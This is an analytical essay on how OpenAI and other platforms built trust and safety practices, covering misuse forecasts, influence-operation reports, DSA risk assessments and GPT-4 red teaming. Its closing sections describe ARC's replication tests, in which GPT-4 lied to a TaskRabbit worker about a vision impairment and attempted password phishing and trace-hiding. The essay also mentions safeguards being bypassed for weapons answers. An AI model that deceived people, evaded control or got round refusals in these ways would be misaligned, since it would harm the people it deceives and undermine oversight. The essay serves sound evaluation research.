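The live examples made a large difference in every row, which is the best quantitative evidence that OpenAI learned from running the service. The synthetic examples helped less, but the comparison is unfair. Many were sentence templates meant to teach the classifier to distinguish hatred of a group of people from hatred of, say, black cats, so there was little reason to expect them to help much with self-harm.

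For categories with almost no public data, the researchers also had GPT-3 write examples, specifying the narrator, the type of text and the spelling mistakes. They used these examples to train the first version of the classifier and the first annotators. A lab can therefore build a detector for content that has hardly ever appeared in its traffic, provided that someone has thought of the category.

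None of the eight labels covered fraud, propaganda, malware or weapons. Some of these would have been hard to add, because a false news story may look just like a true one, and such a classifier scores the text, not what a reader could do with it. The researchers did carry out red teaming before each new version, but they were looking for errors in the classifier. They found, for example, that the "#" symbol alone raised the hate score, apparently because many hateful training examples were tweets. Language coverage was also a weakness, as it had been in Myanmar. Only about 5% of the training samples were not in English, and the researchers had not rigorously tested the classifier on other languages.

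### Willner and the origin of the habits

Dave Willner, who wrote Facebook's first systematic rules, left the company in 2013. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, he joined Airbnb in 2015, where he built the community policy team and also ran quality and training for the trust staff. He left in 2021 and began consulting for OpenAI, then became its first head of trust and safety. NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down* (2023) dates that appointment to February 2022. He resigned in July 2023, citing the strain on his family life. Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023) reports that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over the team temporarily while he stayed on as an adviser until the end of the year.

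OpenAI had its review of applications, its banned uses, its first filter and the monitoring that found the AI Dungeon stories in place by the spring of 2021, before Willner held any post there. The large layoffs at Twitter, Meta and other platforms began in late 2022, too late to explain these methods. Some of the trust and safety staff who were laid off may have gone to AI labs, but how many is unclear.

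The early work also did not depend on platform veterans. Todor Markov, the first author of the classifier paper, is a deep learning researcher, although the episode notes for *GPT4*, a podcast from the Integrity Institute, an association of platform safety staff, describe both him and Willner as "integrity professionals". Markov and his colleagues cited the moderation systems of YouTube and Reddit as existing examples, so OpenAI could borrow from platforms without hiring their staff.

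Running a public service probably explains OpenAI's use of platform methods better than hiring does. Any company that lets strangers generate text will attract spammers, and it must then decide whom to cut off, under what rule and on what evidence. Within its first year of sales, OpenAI had settled on answers much like Facebook's. Willner may well have improved the system and made it more consistent, but no abrupt change in method followed his appointment. If enforcement habits narrowed what OpenAI's staff looked for, those habits had begun to form in the daily work of running the service, before any platform veteran led the team.

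Willner sees the two fields as closely related. In the Harvard talk that Iyer transcribed, he argued that controlling a generative model's output means moderating either what users type or what the model produces. He said reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding preferred responses, shares the difficulties of moderation because someone must first sort responses into good and bad. When ChatGPT launched, for example, it refused to give facts about sharks because OpenAI had taught it that violence was bad and it applied that lesson too broadly.

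The controls resemble those of social networks, but they operate under different conditions. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, points out that social networks mostly moderate content after it appears, while chatbots mostly moderate before the user sees anything, often without the user noticing. Chatbots also usually serve one person at a time. A bystander can report a threatening post on Facebook, but nobody else is present in a private conversation with a model, and a user who gets the harmful text he asked for has no reason to complain. An AI lab therefore lacks much of the user reporting that Facebook relied on and has to search its own traffic instead.

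Willner's argument is also about how to sort text once someone knows what to look for. At the start of the talk, he acknowledged that these models present novel risks but chose not to discuss those risks. Moderators can label instructions as dangerous without knowing whether they would work, which is what a capability evaluation has to find out.

### The review of March 2022

On 3 March 2022, a month into Willner's tenure, OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, an account of its first two years of selling access. The eight authors included Adler but not Willner. Miles Brundage, who led policy research, was listed first, and most of the others were also policy or safety researchers. In the paper, therefore, people whose job was to look ahead assess how their forecasts had fared.

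OpenAI had studied the malicious use of AI since 2018, particularly influence operations, which are covert campaigns to shape public opinion. It had recently helped organise a workshop on them. It therefore first aimed its guidelines and detection systems at misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its model for writing code. The company detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3, but their purposes were much more varied than propaganda, and included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had failed to anticipate some of these uses and had expected others to be less common.

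OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because of a reasonable forecast that turned out to be wrong. People had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier influence operations, and a model that could write them would save propagandists labour. OpenAI later tested longer outputs in a pilot study with a few customers and found that the cap had little effect on policy violations. It came to suspect that the greater danger was short posts that amplify misleading content or increase engagement with it.

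The pilot is good evidence that the cap did little against ordinary rule-breaking, but weaker evidence about propaganda, because a count of policy violations does not measure whether a campaign changed anyone's mind. OpenAI may have detected little propaganda overall either because little existed or because it went unnoticed. Spam is repetitive and racist role-play is easy to recognise, but a competent propagandist's requests may look like a marketing agency's. The review gives no counts for each type of misuse, so readers can't tell how far off the forecasts were.

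OpenAI also admitted that it had taken longer to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy. AI Dungeon is a plausible example, though the review doesn't name it. Such delays are to be expected in an enforcement system, since staff without a rule must first argue about whether anything is wrong. OpenAI further admitted that it had filtered toxic text from GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have for a product, because it had treated the model as an internal research project. The developers could have dealt with that problem before OpenAI sold any access to the model.

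### The case for learning from release

OpenAI claimed that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. By then it had ended the waiting list for new customers because it was more confident of detecting misuse. It described its approach, in effect iterative deployment, as continuous iteration with risk analysis before release, a small initial group of users, pilots, limits on how fast customers could use the service, and reviews of incidents. It noted that other developers might reasonably choose differently.

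The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic general argument for this approach in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear and learn from them. He argued that people cannot foresee most dangers, so a society that forbids every trial that might end in error gives up the knowledge and wealth that would make it safer. He still supported anticipation where people can predict a danger well.

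Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They recommend resilience as the main strategy and think most defences against misuse belong outside the model. For example, a marketer and a fraudster could use the same persuasive email, and the text alone may not show who is using it.

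The GPT-3 service supports the view that labs can learn about misuse by releasing their models. OpenAI's experts prepared for the wrong mixture of abuses and learned the actual mixture from how customers used the service. The first cases of medical spam did limited damage, and OpenAI could close the accounts. Real traffic also improved the classifier far more than public data had. However, OpenAI learned its lesson about the length cap from a deliberate pilot with a few customers, not from a harmful incident. AI Dungeon players had also described their problem in public long before OpenAI acted, so release helps only if someone examines the information it produces.

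The objection from irreversible harm is weaker for GPT-3 than for some later possibilities. OpenAI had said it was selling access to the model instead of publishing it partly because access could be withdrawn. Withdrawing access stops future use, but the customer keeps any text already generated. This hardly matters if the text is an advertisement, but it would matter a great deal if the text were working instructions for a biological weapon.

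Some dangers also come without a small first incident to learn from. Suppose, as an invented example, that spam causes 1,000 incidents a year at $1,000 each, or $1 million in total. A catastrophic misuse has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would cost $10 billion, so its expected cost is $10 million a year. After ten years, the company will have seen 10,000 cases of spam and, with 99% probability, no catastrophe. If it sets its priorities by what it has observed, it will spend everything on the smaller danger. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 doesn't show whether such a danger existed, because two years without a catastrophe would be likely either way.

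A defender of resilience could reply that catastrophes usually have precursors. People would probably try and fail to get a model's help with weapons before anyone succeeded, and a company watching for such attempts would be warned. This is a fair point, but the company would have to decide to watch for them, and the 2022 classifier had no label for weapons. The company might also have little time to respond if the next model could give the help that the last one could not.

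OpenAI's staff had argued over this. Adler learned of the dispute mostly second-hand, because it had largely played out before he arrived. As he understood it, everyone saw the value of learning from deployment, but past some point releasing a system would be irresponsible no matter how much the company would learn from it. Within about a week of his arrival, a group of senior staff announced that they were leaving to found Anthropic. He thinks they objected less to selling AI than to selling it before the company was ready.

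The claim that OpenAI learned more from deployment than from research also depends on how good the research was. In the same review, OpenAI complained that existing academic tests were often too narrow or too broad, or bore little resemblance to how people used its models. It could easily learn more from release than from tests like those. Well-designed tests of what a model can do might have compared better with release, and they would not have required anyone to be harmed first. After GPT-4, Adler, who had run the enforcement loop, moved from product work to OpenAI's governance team and, with a colleague, Rosie Campbell, led its work on dangerous capability evaluations. He recalls that his earlier tasks had mostly concerned immediate problems.

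## Platform specialists looking ahead: the AI propaganda forecast and the EU's risk assessments

In October 2021, while he was still writing rules for GPT-3's customers, Adler took part in a two-day workshop on how propagandists might use language models. OpenAI had worried about disinformation from the start. It organised the workshop with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of social media. The 30 participants were specialists in AI, influence operations and policy, including machine learning researchers, academics and Yoel Roth, who led work on site integrity at Twitter.

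Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) built on these discussions in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, but did not claim to speak for all the participants. Their report is the best evidence that people who fight abuse on platforms can anticipate harms, although they did so alongside people from other backgrounds. Two of its six authors worked on it while at OpenAI.

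### The forecast

Goldstein and colleagues identified four things a propagandist would need: a model that writes realistic text, access to that model, a way to spread the text, and readers who are open to influence. Each offers a chance to intervene. Developers could build models that stick more closely to the facts, or restrict who uses them. Social networks could work with AI companies to identify generated posts, or require proof that a person is behind each account. Schools and other institutions could teach people to judge what they read. Goldstein and colleagues did not endorse any of these measures and expected no single one to be enough.

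These four stages amount to a threat model of the kind that a dangerous capability evaluation starts from.

Goldstein and colleagues then made predictions about actors, behaviour and content, three headings that disinformation researchers already used. Cheaper text would attract more propagandists and give an advantage to firms that run campaigns for hire. Campaigns would grow, and it would become cheaper to use existing tactics, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it to others. New tactics might appear, such as using chatbots to argue with people one at a time. Messages would become more convincing, because a model can make up for a propagandist's poor grasp of the local language or culture. They would also be harder to discover, because researchers often catch a campaign when many accounts post identical text, and a model can word each post differently.

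Some of the evidence came from people with no malicious purpose. A Harvard medical student used GPT-2 to write comments for a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people. In another experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students, to 7,132 state legislators. On some topics, the legislators answered both kinds equally often. These experiments tested a capability before anyone was known to have abused it on a large scale.

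The report also has a simple calculation of when a model saves a propagandist money. Suppose an employee earns a wage of w per hour and can write L_h posts in that time. Writing n posts then costs:

n × w ÷ L_h

If a model writes the posts, someone must still check them. Let L_r be the number an employee can review in an hour, p the share that turn out to be usable, and c the cost of generating each one. To get n usable posts, the employee must review n ÷ p of them, so the cost is:

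(n ÷ p) × (c + w ÷ L_r)

When c is close to zero, the model is cheaper if L_r ÷ L_h is greater than 1 ÷ p. For example, an employee who earns $10 an hour and writes ten posts an hour costs $1 per post. If he can review 100 posts an hour and one in five is usable, each usable post costs 50 cents. If only one in twenty is usable, each costs $2, and it is cheaper for him to write them himself.

This is close to a measure of uplift because it compares the model with the labour propagandists already use. But it covers only the cost of writing and leaves out the cost of finding an audience, which later mattered more.

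Goldstein and colleagues did consider abilities that no model yet had. They thought models might become persuasive in long conversations simply because developers made them larger. In that case, they argued, many AI projects would be risky whatever their makers intended. They admitted that such abilities were hard to predict and listed them among the critical unknowns. Another unknown was when easy-to-use tools for generating text would reach the public, which happened when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months before the report came out.

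The report set no capability threshold and did not commit anyone to a decision. It stated that its projections were not meant as explicit forecasts and gave no probabilities or dates, so readers can check the direction of its predictions but not their precision.

### What the propagandists did

OpenAI has since published regular reports on the people it bans for misuse, including those who run influence operations. It describes how far a campaign spread using the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he began co-writing the reports. The scale runs from 1 to 6. A Category 1 campaign stays within its own circle on one platform, and a Category 2 campaign typically appears on several platforms without reaching real communities. A Category 3 campaign reaches several communities on several platforms, and in Category 4 mainstream media have picked up the material. The top two categories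 are for campaigns that celebrities amplify or that provoke a government response or violence.

In its first report on the subject, in May 2024, OpenAI rated none of the five operations above Category 2. The ratings below come from three later OpenAI reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), and another edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, which covers the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts.

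| Operation | Probable origin | Category | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News, as rated in October 2024 | Russia | 3 | Apparent partnerships with British websites |
| Stop News, as rated in October 2025 | Russia | 2 | The partnerships were probably fictional |
| Nine—emdash Line | China | 2 | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| Tech and Tariffs | Possibly China | 1 | Activity on one platform only |
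| Fish Food | Russia | Top end of 3 | Wide spread across social media |
| No Bell | Russia | Low end of 4 | Articles on African news websites |
| Trolling Stone | Several countries | Low end of 4 | Articles on Argentine news websites |

The higher ratings in 2026 do not necessarily mean that propaganda became more effective. Trolling Stone defended an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and its typical Facebook post drew fewer than ten reactions. It reached Category 4 because regional news sites published some of its articles. No Bell placed its articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who apparently does not exist. The scale measures where material spread, but not how many people believed it, which is the fourth stage in the forecast.

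Fish Food allows an unusually clean comparison between accounts, because its main user generated seven tweets from a single prompt and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed, but wording probably doesn't explain a gap of that size. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

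The prediction about cheaper versions of existing tactics has held up best. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of all kinds, and it repeatedly found people adding AI to their existing methods. The prediction about firms for hire has also held up well. Stop News looked like the work of a marketing company that also advertised online gambling, and one part of Trolling Stone was linked to a contractor in Pakistan. A user connected with Rybar, the Russian media network behind Fish Food, asked ChatGPT to help with commercial plans to interfere in Africa, with budgets of up to $600,000 a year.

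Chatbots that talk to targets one at a time did appear, but the clearest example was used for fraud rather than propaganda. Scammers, probably in Cambodia, bought advertisements that led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which passed them on to human operators. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an apparently novel propaganda tactic, in which accounts with invented American and Chinese immigrant identities encouraged an influencer who criticised the United States. The choice of target was the new part, since people have long been able to write flattering comments without AI. The same report covers a campaign against American data centres, whose effect PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026) summed up as "basically nothing".

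The prediction that campaigns would be harder to discover was partly right. Models made it easy to vary the wording of posts, but many operators still reused old hashtags, stock photos and suspicious account names. Some removed the long dashes that readers had come to associate with ChatGPT, which left a garbled sentence on one Ghanaian site. Propagandists who used ChatGPT also exposed their drafts, instructions and staff reports to OpenAI, material that no platform would have seen. OpenAI began investigating No Bell after a tip from Meta, which supports the forecast's suggestion that platforms and AI companies cooperate.

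A refusal by a single model may achieve little. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports described a wider effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models. The posts against Takaichi that OpenAI identified had hardly any audience.

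All this evidence comes from a company reporting on abuse of its own product, and it covers only the people the company caught. In the blog post *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security expert Schneier (2025) expected that within a year such users would run models on their own machines, where the company could not see them. The most competent propagandists may already have done so. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the claim that AI has made known forms of propaganda cheaper than for the claim that AI has made little difference. Weak reach also does not show that models cannot persuade, since researchers measure persuasiveness separately.

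### What experts expected in 2024

The propaganda forecast covered one harm, which the researchers chose because they expected AI to change it. The more recent *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) drew on a wider range of specialists. It reports on five workshops held between March 2024 and January 2025 with 43 experts from companies, universities and civil society. Each six-hour workshop covered one subject: child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams or violent extremism. Participants heard a talk on generative AI, described memorable experiences with it, and wrote down changes they expected in their field over the next one or two years. They also discussed how attackers might use it, and many wrote an optimistic story about its use against harm.

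The specialists mostly expected more of the threats they already fought. Attackers would work faster, at lower cost and in more languages, and people with little skill could join them. A scammer who had once messaged a few victims could supervise many chatbots. One child safety expert said that reports and other work were in some cases growing by a couple of hundred per cent a year, while resources stagnated.

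Larger volumes can still change the nature of a problem. Fingerprint databases such as PhotoDNA worked because the same few hundred thousand images of child sexual abuse circulated for many years. Generative AI can produce any number of new ones. One expert had seen new synthetic images of a victim who was by then an adult. Here the participants identified a real change in capability and explained why an established defence would fail against it.

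A few went further. An expert on extremism expected that within two years a model would make it easy to produce 3D-printed weapons. Another had bypassed the safeguards of existing models and obtained answers about bombs and CBRN weapons. This is a useful warning, but it does not establish uplift, because the answers might have been wrong or no better than a search engine's, and the workshop was not designed to test this.

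Several participants objected to the attention given to distant dangers. One complained that companies spent money on what they would build in ten years instead of solving present problems. The expert who worried about 3D-printed weapons also thought their own focus was too much on the next few years when current harm was so apparent. People with overloaded queues have good reason to feel this way. The explanation from habit would predict this attitude, but a shortage of staff would also produce it.

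The method probably pushed the answers towards familiar harms. The researchers chose five established kinds of abuse and recruited experts in each, so scam experts, for example, talked about scams. Four of the five authors worked at Google, which also hosted the workshops. The study shows what these specialists think about in their own fields, but not how they would have assessed a model's most dangerous abilities if asked.

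### A legal duty to assess risks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that come from the design, operation or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year, and before they introduce any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

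The article lists four groups of risk: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children and people's physical or mental well-being. For the last three, the law covers "actual or foreseeable" effects, so a company must consider foreseeable harms even if they haven't happened yet. It must also weigh how severe and how likely each risk is.

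Article 35 then requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they have found. A company might redesign a feature, change its moderation, test its recommendation algorithms or label deepfakes. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

If only the lack of a mandate had kept trust and safety teams from looking ahead, these duties should have changed their work. The first round of assessments, which the companies published in late 2024, offers mixed evidence that they did. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of advocacy organisations, reviewed the assessments in 2025 and criticised the companies for concentrating on what users post and paying too little attention to risks from the design of their own services. It also found too little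 data to judge whether the companies' protective measures worked.

Habit could explain the problems these criticisms describe, because moderators deal with posts every day and rarely with product design. But companies also have a legal reason to be vague. If a company frankly described how its recommendation system harms teenagers, the description could become evidence against it, whereas by describing harmful users it puts the blame elsewhere. The published versions may also omit candid internal work, since the law lets companies remove confidential information.

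### Grok's image features

A case against X, formerly Twitter, centred on the duty to assess a feature before launch. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was built into X and could alter photographs on request. Around the start of 2026, users asked it to remove the clothes from pictures of women and, in some cases, children, and it often did so. X then restricted the feature, and in mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

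On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened formal proceedings under the DSA to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features, including the spread of illegal sexual images and harm to women. The proceedings also cover whether X carried out a specific risk assessment and sent it to the Commission before deploying features with a critical impact. The Commission extended its December 2023 investigation of X to include X's move to a recommendation system based on Grok. Opening proceedings does not establish a breach, but the Commission said the risks appeared to have materialised.

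X could hardly have claimed that nobody foresaw this, because Kelley's participants had discussed apps that undress people in photographs, and their use by teenagers, at least a year earlier. One warned that anybody with a single photo online could become a victim, and another said that before AI, attackers had needed Photoshop, skill and time to make such pictures. A failure to act on what people in trust and safety already knew would point to the priorities of the company's leaders, or to the weak position of its safety staff, more than to a lack of foresight in the profession.

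Testing the feature would also have been simple. Before launch, staff could have photographed consenting adult colleagues, asked Grok in several hundred different ways to undress them in the pictures, and counted how often it produced such an image. An ordinary policy reviewer could have judged the results by looking at them.

Article 34 is not limited to harms as easy to recognise as this one. Its list includes public security and public health, so a platform that added a chatbot able to help with biological weapons might have to assess that danger before launch. But the duty applies to operators of large platforms and search engines, and a company that sells access to a model through an API could fall outside it. The assessment would also need a different kind of test, one that involves biologists. Specialists in abuse could describe who might want a chatbot's help to grow a dangerous virus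 and how that person would try to get around the safeguards, but they could not judge on their own whether the help was any good.

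## GPT-4, 2022–2023: who tested what

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the models behind its GPT-3 service, it brought in chemists and nuclear specialists to find out what the model could help malicious users do. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and reached the public in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a published report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards, describes the testing between those dates. OpenAI also had a trust and safety team by then, under Dave Willner, so the case shows how a lab with both trust and safety staff and capability testers divided the work.

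### The testers

OpenAI began recruiting outside testers in August 2022 and engaged more than 50. It looked mainly for people in thirteen fields: fairness, alignment research, industry trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. It therefore recruited trust and safety specialists alongside people who had probably never moderated content.

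Murgia (2023) reports in *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen testers, that each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model and most were paid about $100 an hour. On those figures, 50 testers would have worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total, at most about one person's working year, and cost $50,000 to $200,000.

Some testers got access by other routes. Nathan Labenz, co-founder of a company that makes video advertisements with AI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he got in through a customer preview programme because his company had given OpenAI good feedback.

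OpenAI started with a guess about which areas were riskiest, let the experts probe the model, and adjusted its priorities as results came in. It acknowledged that most testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries and had advanced degrees or industry experience. According to Murgia, the only African tester was Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, found that the model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English.

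### How OpenAI chose what to test

OpenAI named two factors in its choice of areas, both based on past observations: risks seen in language models and other AI systems, and fields in which users were showing more interest.

A risk counts as observed only if an earlier system has already shown it. Tests for observed risks therefore measure whether a known problem has become worse, for example whether GPT-4 writes more convincing hate speech than GPT-3 did.

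User interest measures what people do with the models they already have. A growing use will presumably keep growing, but low use is weak evidence of low demand when models can't yet do the task. If GPT-3's answers to difficult chemistry questions were useless, few people would have kept asking, even if they would ask a model that could help.

The two factors don't explain everything OpenAI tested, and OpenAI said it also used others, which it didn't name. Few customers were likely asking GPT-3 about nuclear warheads, so another factor probably led OpenAI to test for nuclear risk. Chemistry could have qualified because of ordinary users, such as students and researchers, and a chemist recruited for that reason might then find something dangerous. A backward-looking criterion can therefore sometimes bring in the right expert by luck.

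### Automated tests of the content policy

Alongside the expert testing, OpenAI built automated tests for categories in its content policy, such as hate speech, advice on self-harm and advice on illegal acts. Each test used prompts designed to draw out one kind of forbidden text. Classifiers and human reviewers then judged the responses to estimate how often the model produced such text. Staff could use the tests to compare successive versions of the model during training.

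OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. On a public set of 100,000 sentence fragments that often lead models to produce abusive text, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

These figures measure what a model will say, which can differ from what it can do. OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4, which had few safeguards, with the version it released. When testers asked how to kill as many people as possible with one dollar, the early version offered suggestions and the released version refused. The released version scores better on a policy test, but it probably still holds most of the same knowledge, which a user can reach by getting round the refusal. OpenAI admitted that users could still do this. When one sample prompt asked for an antisemitic message that Twitter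 would not take down, the released version complied in veiled terms.

The training behind the refusals resembled the enforcement loop. Most of the prompts came from live traffic, with users' consent, and classifiers and human reviewers sorted them into policy categories. People wrote rubrics, and a copy of GPT-4 used them to grade the answers. One sample rubric has 18 options, among them a short apology, a refusal that gives reasons, and an answer containing extremist material. Training rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into similar but acceptable ones, to teach GPT-4 where the boundary lay. Facebook's moderators had learned their manual from borderline examples in much the same way.

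### Tests that needed specialists

Testers checked whether GPT-4 could give people the information they needed to develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. In OpenAI's brief threat model, an attacker needs this information but also materials and laboratory equipment, which export controls and licences make hard to get.

The testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. Research took less time with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the model would be most useful to people without scientific training, because it could collect scattered public information and explain it simply. Many of GPT-4's answers were vague, impractical or wrong, and longer answers were more likely to contain errors. OpenAI stressed that the testers had assessed what the model could do, not how likely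 anyone was to use it for weapons.

This was an early, rough attempt to measure uplift. OpenAI did not report how many questions the testers asked or the average time saved. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), says there was no rigorous comparison of speed. The testers were also specialists, although OpenAI expected novices to benefit most. Time saved by experts is a poor guide to time saved by novices, because a novice might waste weeks on a false answer that an expert can spot at once.

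Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, spent about ten hours testing the model, mostly a version without safeguards. She told Gaulkin that she was looking for anything that made it much more dangerous than Google, and that she "didn't think it was that scary". But she told Murgia that she had not expected such a detailed guide to a cyberattack on military systems. The two accounts are compatible, but they show how much the conclusions of this kind of testing depend on one person's impressions.

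Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent and that, with added software tools, it had found a place to make it. OpenAI, however, reported in the system card that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The two statements may refer to different set-ups. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI described a tester, probably White, who had connected GPT-4 to a search of scientific papers, a database of molecules and a chemical catalogue. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, this system found alternative compounds that the tester could buy. Proposing a molecule is also much easier than making it or showing that it works. Still, a test of the model alone would have missed part of what it could do with tools that any competent programmer could add.

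Other specialists tested capabilities closer to platform work. Security experts found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short programs but was poor at writing code to exploit them. It could draft realistic phishing emails if given background on the target. Testers also thought it could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor, which is close to what Goldstein and colleagues had forecast.

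The weapons work included a threat model, a test and a comparison, which are the first three parts of a dangerous capability evaluation, but OpenAI published no threshold that would have triggered a particular decision. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Cambridge, told Gaulkin that he had not seen a developer report weapons tests of an actual system in this way before.

### The replication test

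OpenAI also gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that studies whether AI systems will do what people intend, early access to GPT-4. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI called this risk speculative.

The reasons for the test were mostly theoretical. An AI system will achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more money and computing power and nobody switches it off. A capable enough system might therefore seek these things even if its designers never asked it to. OpenAI cited some evidence of such tendencies in existing models, but the argument did not depend on user complaints or a growing market for the behaviour.

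Beth Barnes led ARC's evaluation team and had previously worked on alignment at DeepMind and OpenAI. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, she argued that the damage from most technologies is limited because a person has to decide to use them, and that this limit doesn't apply to a system that acts alone. Her team imagined the easiest way an AI system could take over, identified the hardest steps and built tasks around them.

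ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. The question was whether such a program, on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included:

- tricking a particular person into giving up a password
- installing an open-source language model on a new server
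- hiding its traces on the server it was using
- hiring people for small jobs through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website

If the model failed, the testers asked whether it might have succeeded with slightly different tools, supplied them and tried again. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a person acted as one and clicked on things at its command. Barnes thought this fair because other developers were already building browsers for AI models. Testers sometimes chose the best of several options the model produced. They also sometimes corrected a fact it had invented, to see whether it would then succeed or whether its reasoning had a deeper problem.

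ARC's testers were trying to make the model succeed, whereas the policy tests rewarded it for holding back. Barnes noted that when a model fails at a task, it may be refusing or unable. She considered refusals too fragile for safety to depend on.

In one famous episode, GPT-4 contacted a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. This showed that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie without instructions to lie, but little about whether it could replicate, which would require many harder steps in sequence. In the password task, Barnes recalled, GPT-4 knew what a scammer does but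 tried to send the email before building the fake website it would link to.

ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of it. But ARC could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on examples of the task, and it never had access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. In a statement published when the model was already on sale, OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge it.

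The same team, by then independent and renamed METR, later continued part of the unfinished work. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave twelve tasks to four AI agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, without human corrections. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The released version of GPT-4 completed three tasks that the early version had failed, which confirmed the difference between versions that OpenAI had warned about but did not overturn the earlier conclusion.

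By June 2023, Barnes's team was also drafting a capability threshold based on whether a model could plausibly replicate itself if no one tried to stop it. She argued that labs should check this both before building much larger models and before releasing them, because use inside a company could be almost as risky as public release. A trust and safety team that monitors only customers would miss that internal use.

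### What the credits show

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the staff who worked on the model by task. Three trust and safety groups, for policy, engineering, and monitoring and response, come under Deployment. The groups have 15 different members, including Willner, who is in two of them. The weapons tests come under Evaluation and analysis, where Sarah Shoker is the only person credited with red teaming on non-proliferation, international humanitarian law and national security.

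Many of OpenAI's trust and safety staff are also listed in the evaluation groups, so enforcement and the assessment of dangerous capabilities seem to have been less separate than the headings suggest.

| Group under Evaluation and analysis | People named | Also in a trust and safety group |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and national security red teaming | 1 | 0 |
| Safety and policy evaluations | 24 | 3 |
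| OpenAI's own adversarial testers | 62 | 7 |
| System card and broader impacts | 42 | 8, including Willner |

These counts leave out repeated names and assume that a tester listed only as "Janko" is Janko Altenschmidt of the monitoring group. Twelve of the 15 trust and safety staff appear in at least one evaluation group. Rosie Campbell, one of the three who do not, is credited only for trust and safety policy. She later led OpenAI's dangerous capability evaluations with Steven Adler, who is credited both as an early programme manager for the release and as an internal tester. The separation was therefore partial, although nobody from the three groups appears beside Shoker.

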